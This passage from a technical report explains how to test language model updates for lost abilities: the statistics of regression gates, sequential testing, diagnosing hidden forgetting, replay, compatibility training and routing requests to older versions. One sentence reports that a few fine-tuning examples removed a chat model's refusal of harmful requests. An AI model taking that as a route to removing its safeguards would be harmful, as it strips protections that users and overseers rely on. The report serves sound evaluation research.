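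Choosing among many versions of an update can have an effect similar to deliberately attacking the test. Zhang and colleagues simulated a search through 100 updates that were all slightly harmful. When they applied the non-inferiority test to each without correction, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% error rate by the number of updates reduced this to 3.0%. A team should therefore search for a good version on development data and submit only one candidate to the final test, or correct for the number it submits.

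Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, built a system that calculates how many labelled items a series of tests needs. A developer writes a release condition, such as a gain of more than two points over the old version, and states how precise and reliable the test must be. To estimate one accuracy to within $\epsilon$, with at most a probability $\delta$ of a larger error, the basic formula is

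$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

For a series of $H$ tests whose results the developers never see, the system replaces $\delta$ with $\delta/H$. If the developers learn after every test whether the model passed, each result can influence the next model. There are $2^H$ possible sequences of results, and the guarantee has to cover every model these sequences might lead to, so the system uses $\delta/2^H$. The table shows the number of labels for $\delta = 0.0001$.

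| Tests on the same items | Within 5 points | Within 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1,842 | 46,052 |
| 32, results hidden from developers | 2,536 | 63,381 |
| 32, results shown to developers | 6,279 | 156,956 |

The test set must be about 2.5 times as large if the results are shown. Comparing two versions takes even more labels, because the basic method estimates each version's accuracy separately. To make 32 comparisons accurate to within one percentage point, it needs 267,385 labels if the results are hidden and 641,684 if they are shown.

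Paired results reduce these numbers. If the two versions give different answers to at most 10% of the questions, the requirement drops to about 29,000 with hidden results and 67,000 with visible ones. Only the questions with different answers need labels, so a single update may need about 2,200 labels.

After 32 tests, the developers must supply a new test set and can use the old one for tuning. Renggli and colleagues planned for about one test a day. Cursor can release a version every five hours, which would use up the test set in less than a week. Alternatively, the developers can see the results but replace the test set the first time a model passes. This needs no more labels than hiding the results, because every result before the first pass is a failure, leaving only one possible sequence to consider.

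Blum and Hardt's Ladder method limits what developers learn from each test by reporting a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeating the previous best. With ordinary scoring, developers can create an error that grows with the square root of the number of submissions. The Ladder's guaranteed limit on the error grows much more slowly, as a power of the logarithm of that number.

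Blum and Hardt found little overfitting of this kind in 1,785 submissions to a real competition, and the Ladder ranked them in nearly the same order as ordinary scoring. The Ladder cannot serve as a regression alarm, because it reports the old best score when performance falls. Developers could use it for the score they see during training, while the gate uses the full results of a hidden suite.

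### Stopping when the evidence is clear

All the tests described so far assume that developers choose the number of items in advance. If they instead check an ordinary p-value after every few items and stop as soon as it falls below 0.05, they will raise a false alarm more than 5% of the time. Sequential tests avoid this, and several papers from 2026 apply them to comparisons of language models.

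One approach treats the test as a series of bets. Suppose a developer starts with a stake of 1 and bets that an update is harmful. Each negative flip multiplies the stake by 1.5, and each positive flip multiplies it by 0.5. If the update is harmless, the two are equally likely and the stake does not grow on average. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the developer checks. With 8 negative and 3 positive flips, the stake is $1.5^8 \times 0.5^3 \approx 3.2$, which is below 20. With 32 negative and 12 positive flips, it is about 105. If the flips kept arriving in those proportions, the stake would pass 20 after about 30 flips, so the developer could stop after roughly 270 of the 400 items.

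*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) uses such bets to decide whether accuracy has improved by more than a tolerance, worsened by more than that, or stayed within it. Its method, SOLD, is meant for answers that people have to grade. A second language model, the judge, predicts how each answer's correctness has changed. People then label a selection of answers, one at a time, to correct the judge's estimate.

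The hard part is choosing which answers to label. A common rule is to label mostly the answers that the judge is unsure about and rarely the others. But an answer that the judge is 99% sure has improved may have got worse, and a single such mistake could change the estimate drastically. The bets must stay small to allow for this, so evidence builds up slowly even if the judge makes no such mistake. SOLD therefore labels each answer with a probability at least proportional to how far the true result could fall below the judge's prediction. In simulations and on two public datasets, it needed fewer labels in total than the other methods. The common rule needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%.

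Zhou and colleagues' guarantee covers accuracy on a fixed pool of prompts, so it gives no protection if developers have fitted the model to that pool. The method also tests only overall accuracy, not separate categories. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) tests ten groups of items separately and limits the chance of a false finding in any of them. It compares larger and smaller versions of old models such as GPT-2, and the larger model did better in every group. Detecting a small loss between similar versions would be a harder test.

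For a multiple-choice suite that a program can grade, sequential testing saves only running time. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) notes that the repeated checks take some computation, but often less than they save.

### A gate for one category

Suppose developers have a category of 100 items and set a tolerance of five points. They accept a 5% risk of passing an update that truly loses five points, and they want a harmless update to pass 90% of the time. Past harmless updates have flipped about 10% of the answers.

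With 100 items, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.10/100}$, or 3.2 points. To pass, the measured change minus $1.645 \times 3.2 = 5.2$ points must be no lower than −5. The new version therefore has to beat the old one by at least one item, which a harmless update will do slightly less than half the time. The number of items that meets both requirements is

$$N = \frac{f\,(1.645 + 1.28)^2}{m^2} = \frac{0.10 \times 8.56}{0.05^2} \approx 343$$

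Here 1.645 corresponds to the 5% risk and 1.28 to the 90% chance of passing. The table gives approximate results for other tolerances and flip rates.

| Tolerance | 5% of answers flip | 10% flip | 20% flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 40 | 90 | 170 |
| 5 points | 170 | 340 | 690 |
| 2 points | 1,100 | 2,100 | 4,300 |
| 1 point | 4,300 | 8,600 | 17,000 |

Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of items required. If the developers keep their 100 items, the smallest tolerance that meets both requirements is about nine points. That is enough to catch a sudden drop of 30 points, but a slow decline could continue for several updates before the gate blocked it, even with a fixed reference.

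Suppose they extend the category to 350 items instead. Three updates might then give these results, with ranges of 1.645 standard errors on either side:

| Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Change | Plausible range | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | −1.1 | −4.0 to +1.7 | Pass |
| 28 | 10 | −5.1 | −8.0 to −2.3 | Hold |
| 44 | 8 | −10.3 | −13.6 to −7.0 | Reject |

The second update's drop is statistically significant (p < 0.01), but the true loss could be above or below the tolerance. Testing more questions would show which. Asking the same questions repeatedly, as Cacioli did, reduces the noise from randomness in the model's answers, but the result still depends on which 350 questions the developers happened to choose.

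Each category needs more items if the suite has more categories. With 50 independent categories, each needs about 810 items for a harmless update to have a 90% chance of passing all of them. Zhang and colleagues' formula, which makes no assumption about how many answers flip, gives about 14,300 items per category.

Testing several updates on the same items also raises the number of items needed. If the 5% risk has to cover 20 updates, then by Renggli and colleagues' reasoning the single category needs about 670 items when the developers do not see the results, and about 1,750 when they do.

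## After a failed test: trials of diagnosis, repair and fallback

When a category fails the gate, developers can discard the update and keep the old version, but they then lose whatever the update was meant to add. To avoid this, they can repair the new model, retrain it in a way that protects the old ability, or send some requests to the old version. The best choice depends partly on whether the new model has lost the ability or only stopped showing it.

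### Checking whether the ability is still there

The easiest check is to try a different prompt or scoring rule. Harmon and colleagues' coding models, for example, seemed to have forgotten a lot because they wrapped their answers in code. If the score stays low, developers can briefly retrain a copy of the model on old material and see how much the score recovers.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, ran this check on a model that had learned facts about 100,000 invented people, such as their birthdays and employers. They had trained it first on statements of these facts and then on questions about them. Next they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 of 62,500 steps.

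At points throughout this run, Zheng and colleagues took a copy of the model, trained it for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps recovered almost completely, and copies from the end of the run still reached 96%. The model had therefore kept nearly all the old facts while failing most questions about them. They conclude that it had lost "task alignment", meaning the ability to apply what it knows to a particular task.

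The test works because the facts are arbitrary. One person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so correct answers on the second half must come from what the model had stored earlier. This doesn't hold for a skill such as unit conversion, because retraining on half of the items could teach the model to solve the other half from scratch. A team would then need to train a comparison model that never had the skill. If the updated model relearns the skill much faster than the comparison model learns it, some of the skill has survived. Luo and colleagues made this comparison with their artificial grammar and found that the speed advantage mostly disappeared after the late loss, so repairing a failed category early may take less retraining.

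Sometimes very little retraining is enough to repair a regression. In one experiment, a few training examples removed a chat model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, and ten examples of refusals restored it almost completely. But a repaired model is a new version, so the developers have to run the whole suite on it again, including the tests of what the update was supposed to teach.

### What can hide a fact

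Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, asked what hides old facts and whether more training on new facts can bring the old ones back. They trained a small transformer on two groups of invented people, A and B. For each kind of fact, such as hometown, they split the possible answers between the groups. They then trained the model only on new people.

When the new people's answers came from both sets, the model slowly and steadily forgot both old groups. When the answers came only from B's set, recall of A collapsed, partly recovered even though A never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined again. Recall of B was mostly unaffected by the collapse.

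For example, suppose the correct answer to a question about someone in group A is Boston, with a logit of 8. The next-highest logit among A's answers is 5, and the highest among B's is 4. Training on the new people then raises the logits of all B's answers by 6. The top B answer now has a logit of 10, so the model gives that answer, though Boston still leads the other A answers by 3. If the developers could subtract the 6 from B's logits, the model would answer correctly again.

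This shared change arises because the questions resemble one another. In a simplified mathematical model, Palit and colleagues represent each fact by a vector, called a key, that combines a part common to all facts, $\mu$, with a part of its own, $e_i$:

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

The larger $\alpha$ is, the more alike the keys are. A training step at learning rate $\eta$ then moves the internal state $h_a$ of every old fact by roughly

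$$\Delta h_a \approx -\eta\,\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average error signal from the new facts. If the new answers all come from one set, their errors push in the same direction and the shift builds up. If they come from both sets, the errors largely cancel.

The recovery depends on normalization, a standard operation that keeps the length of the internal state fixed. As the shared shift grows, the part specific to each fact therefore shrinks. This helps at first with the new people, because their specific parts still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with them, so training reduces it and many old facts become readable again. Meanwhile, changes specific to each old fact accumulate, and training does not reverse them.

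To test this explanation in the transformer, Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in the logits of the old facts. The collapse disappeared, and only the slow decline remained. Across different learning rates and batch sizes, the low point came at nearly the same accuracy on the new facts, although the number of steps needed to reach it varied threefold. Higher learning rates made the collapse deeper.

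The result carried over only partly to OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with 1 billion weights. The researchers tracked real facts the model could already recall while training it on new ones. When the new facts were randomly chosen ones about invented people, its recall of the old facts collapsed, recovered and then eroded, as before. But when they trained it on the manufacturers of real products, its recall of the old facts never recovered, even after it had learned every new fact. A product's type gives a clue to its manufacturer, so the shared shift remained useful and training did not undo it.

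Real updates probably resemble the second case more often, since real facts tend to follow patterns. A team therefore can't rely on further training to restore a failed category. Palit and colleagues caution that they studied only one pretrained model and that the two kinds of new facts differ in other ways.

Their experiment with OLMo also suggests a check that needs no old training data. They calculated how each weight matrix had changed and removed the strongest direction of that change. This restored most of the old facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The model also lost some new facts, but it still recalled more old facts than an ordinarily trained model with the same accuracy on new ones. A team could apply the edit to a copy of its own model and rerun the failed category of tests. If the score recovers, the update had only hidden the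 ability. If it doesn't, the ability could still be there in a form this edit can't restore.

### How much remains in an image classifier

Retraining and editing show whether a model can produce the old answers again. In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) instead looked for traces of old knowledge inside image classifiers. They trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on successive groups of images and used a sparse autoencoder to split its internal features into simpler components. One component might respond to red objects and another to furry animals.

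After more training, many components that had been active for the old images appeared to be missing. When Filus and colleagues fitted a linear map from the new model's features back to the old model's, many of the missing components reappeared. The network had moved the information rather than deleting it, which is the recoverable loss that Masip and colleagues described.

Recovery was incomplete and varied with the training method. In one two-task experiment, almost no components were still missing after the mapping when the network had been trained with Learning without Forgetting, which trains it to keep giving its earlier outputs. Over ten tasks, more and more components disappeared under every method. The mapping still recovered many of them, but it became slightly less successful with three of the four methods.

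The study probably understates permanent loss, because it counts a component as "decodable" if a classifier can detect it with an F1 score above zero, which takes only one image in which the component is correctly recognised. Fitting the map also requires the old training images and the old model's features. A developer who still has those could use them to check for hidden knowledge, but a network that passes may need more training before its own readout works again.

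### Replay, penalties and frozen layers

If the developers rerun the update, they can try to prevent the loss. Zheng and colleagues compared several ways to do this on their invented people. The table shows accuracy on old and new questions after training.

| Method | Old questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| Penalty for changing important weights (EWC) | 13.5% | 99.9% |
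| Removing a harmful direction from each step | 13.3% | 99.9% |
| Replay of old questions written by the model | 18.9% | 99.9% |
| Subtracting early weight changes afterwards | 22.6% | 99.4% |
| Freezing the bottom seven layers, stopping early | 44.2% | 99.9% |
| Replay of 20% of the real old questions | 76.9% | 99.9% |
| Replay of 50% of the real old questions | 80.6% | 99.9% |

Real old data helped far more than anything else, though increasing the amount from 20% to 50% added less than four points. The model's own questions were a poor substitute because fewer than a fifth were valid and distinct and matched a real old question. The penalty did little because it did not identify the bottom layers as important. Making it ten times stronger reduced accuracy on the new questions to 94.4% and also reduced accuracy on the old ones.

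Subtracting weight changes is one of several methods that combine or adjust the weights of different model versions. Harmon and colleagues tested another, model merging, and found that it did not reliably reduce forgetting in released models.

Zheng and colleagues froze the bottom layers, which process the input first, because early training on the new people had changed them in ways that undid what the model had learned about answering the old questions. With those layers frozen, the model has to reuse them for the new task. The supporting proof is for a stack of linear layers, which is much simpler than a real language model.

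They then tried freezing on longer sequences. Each score below is the average over all tasks in a sequence, measured after training on the last one. The instruction sequence had eight tasks and the other two had ten.

| Frozen layers | Following varied instructions | Editing facts | Learning new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 62.5 | 36.0 |
| 1, after the first task | 47.8 | 70.9 | 37.0 |
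| 2, after the first task | 48.8 | 70.7 | 42.2 |
| 3, after the first task | 50.3 | 56.3 | 39.6 |
| 3, from the start | 53.2 | 53.8 | 33.7 |
| 6, from the start | 51.9 | 51.5 | 30.3 |

Freezing three layers from the start gave the best result on the instruction sequence but worse results than ordinary fine-tuning on the other two. Zheng and colleagues explain that the model already knew the format of the instruction tasks, whereas it had to learn new formats and new facts in the other two sequences. A developer can't assume, without testing, that a setting that works for one kind of update will work for another. In a separate test of refusals, freezing six layers prevented almost all of the loss, but freezing three prevented only about a fifth.

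Changing the source of the new training data may also help. In on-policy training, the model learns from its own answers, which are usually close to what it would already say. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that on-policy reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. But it doesn't guarantee retention. Cognizant found that GRPO, an on-policy method, sometimes caused at least as much forgetting as evolution strategies.

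### Training the new version to agree with the old one

Replay protects abilities by repeating old tasks. Compatibility training aims directly at negative flips by training the new version to imitate the old one, especially where the old one was right. Yan and colleagues introduced this approach for image classifiers under the name positive-congruent training. Their loss function has the form

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i (\alpha + \beta c_i)\,D_i$$

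where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary training loss, $D_i$ measures how far the new model's output on example $i$ is from the old model's, and $c_i$ is 1 if the old model was right and 0 otherwise. The setting $\lambda$ controls the overall strength of the imitation. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 5, the new model has six times as much reason to match the old one where it was right as where it was wrong.

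The weighting matters because simple imitation would also preserve the old model's mistakes. Even with it, there is some conflict between imitating the old model and learning something new, which may require changing many outputs.

*MUSCLE* (2024) adapts the idea to fine-tuned language models using LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the main model stays unchanged. For each update, it trains a compatibility adapter for the new model, and it reports up to 40% fewer negative flips, or answers that change from right to wrong. If an ordinary update caused 10 negative flips per 100 answers, a 40% reduction would leave 6. The experiments covered larger models and new training strategies as well as new data, so the method is not limited to small updates. But 40% is the best result, and the remaining flips could include a loss concentrated in one category.

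FlipGuard, also from 2024, applies a similar constraint to preference training, in which a model learns to produce answers that people prefer. When the model starts to do worse on an item it previously handled well, FlipGuard keeps it closer to its earlier behaviour on that item.

All these methods rely on the assumption that staying close to the old model's outputs protects its abilities. Sheng and Lu note that controlled fine-tuning studies have produced conflicting evidence on this. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between versions was a strong and consistent predictor of forgetting, while Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found it a limited and inconsistent predictor. A team that uses compatibility training should therefore judge it by the retention suite, not by how closely the two models' outputs match.

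### Sending risky requests to the old version

If a repair fails or takes too long, a team can release the new version and let the old one answer the requests that the new one is likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tested whether the warning signals they had compared could identify those requests, using six benchmarks that covered exam questions, mathematics and code. They also tested the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3, which they treated separately from their five updates within model families because the new model was so much stronger.

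Negative flips were common even though nearly all the updates raised accuracy. On the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, the new versions failed between 25% and 29% of the questions that the old versions had answered correctly. On a large set of mathematics problems, updating Mistral from 0.2 to 0.3 raised accuracy by 1.8 points, but the new version failed 248 of the 449 problems that the old one had answered correctly.

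On multiple-choice questions, items were most likely to flip when the old model had been unsure of its answer. The margins stored with a retention suite could therefore help a team find vulnerable items before an update. For code, the old model's confidence often predicted flips little better than chance.

Sheng and Lu measure a signal by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen flip above a randomly chosen item that did not flip. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's low confidence scored between 0.82 and 0.85 on questions the old model had answered correctly, but between 0.59 and 0.63 on all questions. The new model is also unsure about many questions that both versions get wrong, and sending those to the old version doesn't help. The lower figures are the relevant ones because, in real use, nobody knows beforehand which answers the old model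 would get right.

They then simulated sending about 10% of requests to the old model in three cases. For each, they compared the new model's confidence with a signal calculated from both versions.

| Update and test | Flips repaired, two-version signal | Flips repaired, confidence | Flips repaired, random choice | Accuracy change, two-version signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5, mathematics | 26.7% | 40.0% | 10.0% | −0.3 points |
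| Llama 3 to 3.1, code | 30.8% | 15.4% | 10.0% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, code | 29.4% | 0.0% | 9.8% | +1.8 points |

The signals found many more flips than random choice would, but this rarely improved overall accuracy. Sending a request back to the old model can repair a negative flip, but it can also lose an answer that only the new model gets right. In the Llama example, this repaired eight flips and lost about eight correct answers. In the Gemma example, it repaired five flips and lost about two correct answers, a gain of 1.8 points on a test with only 164 items. Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, so a team that has to choose one beforehand should expect a smaller benefit.

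A repair that loses one improvement for each regression it fixes can still be worthwhile if existing users depend on the answers it restores. The team could give those answers more weight than new successes, but it would then have to decide how many improvements it is willing to lose for each regression it fixes.

The amount of extra computation depends on the signal used to choose between the two models. Confidence comes from the new model alone, so the old model runs only on requests sent back to it. The signal that worked for Gemma compares how the two versions predict an answer written by the old model, so the old model has to answer every request before the system can decide which answer to use. This could roughly double the computation if the models are similar in size. Some signals require the old model only to score the new model's answer, which is usually faster than writing one.

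If a retention suite shows that the loss is confined to one category, a simpler option is to send requests in that category to the old version. In the 2,000-item example at the start of this report, the update caused 33 negative flips and 3 positive ones in category Z. Using the old version for Z would repair the 33 and lose the 3, a net gain of 30 correct answers. Overall accuracy would rise from 80.9% to 82.4%, with only 5% of requests going to the old version. But the team would need a reliable way to recognise requests that belong to Z. Sending other requests to the old version by mistake would lower accuracy, since the new version was better at everything else.

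### Carrying an adapter to a new base model

When a provider improves its base model, adapters that customers trained for the old model may also work less well. Gu, Fu and colleagues report in *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* that adapters often perform substantially worse after such an update. Retraining every adapter would be costly for a provider with many customers.

Weight changes from one model can sometimes be reused directly on another when the two base models are similar. Researchers took the weight changes that had turned the base Llama 3.0 into an instruction-following model and added them to the base Llama 3.1 8B. Without further training, its score on an instruction-following test rose by 46.9 points, passing the score of the official instruction-tuned version. This overall score does not show whether the combined model lost some narrower ability.

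An old adapter may not fit the new model. Two of Sheng and Lu's five within-family updates, Qwen 2.5 to 3 and Gemma 1.1 to 2, changed the size of the model's internal state, so an old adapter's matrices would have the wrong dimensions.

*ReLoRA* (2026) proposes a compromise between direct reuse and full retraining. It adjusts the old adapter to fit the new base model, guided by the difference between the two base models' weights. *Heirloom* (2026) studies personal adapters on phones and compares its own method of carrying them over with retraining on the new base. Its experiments cover three upgrades between model generations and one smaller refresh.

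A customer can use the same gate to decide whether to reuse or retrain an adapter when the base model changes. The customer tests the new base with the existing adapter and with a retrained one, comparing each against the old base with its original adapter. If the reused adapter passes, retraining may be unnecessary. If both fail, the customer can stay on the old base for as long as the provider offers it.

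### One update or many

Most of these trials cover a single update, or a short sequence with no gate. Zheng and colleagues and Filus and colleagues both tested sequences of up to ten tasks, but neither group blocked an update after a failed test. Feng and colleagues have come closest to testing a gate over many updates, but they ran simulations on invented sequences of diagnostic models and did not try to repair the rejected ones.

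A repair that works well once could still allow a large loss over time. Suppose each ordinary update makes 5% of the remaining correct answers wrong, and compatibility training lowers this to 3%, the same 40% reduction as the best result in *MUSCLE*. If no answer became right again, 36% of the original correct answers would still be right after 20 ordinary updates, compared with 54% after 20 updates with compatibility training. Some answers would recover in practice, so the real loss would be smaller, but a team could not tell how much smaller from a trial of one update.

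The result also depends on which earlier version the new one is trained to imitate. If each version imitates the one before it, the imitation does nothing to restore an ability that the previous version had already lost. Imitating the original version avoids this but also pulls the model back towards outdated behaviour. Choosing a version is also a problem for fallback. After 20 updates, the third version may be the best at mathematics and the eleventh the best at code, so the team may have to keep several old models running.

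A trial could compare responses to a failed test by applying the same 20 update batches to three copies of a model. One copy would accept every batch, another would reject any batch that failed the retention suite, and the third would attempt a repair after each failure and reject the batch only if the repair didn't work. Testing all three on hidden items after every batch would show whether the repairs prevented a late loss or only postponed it, and how much new learning each policy gave up.
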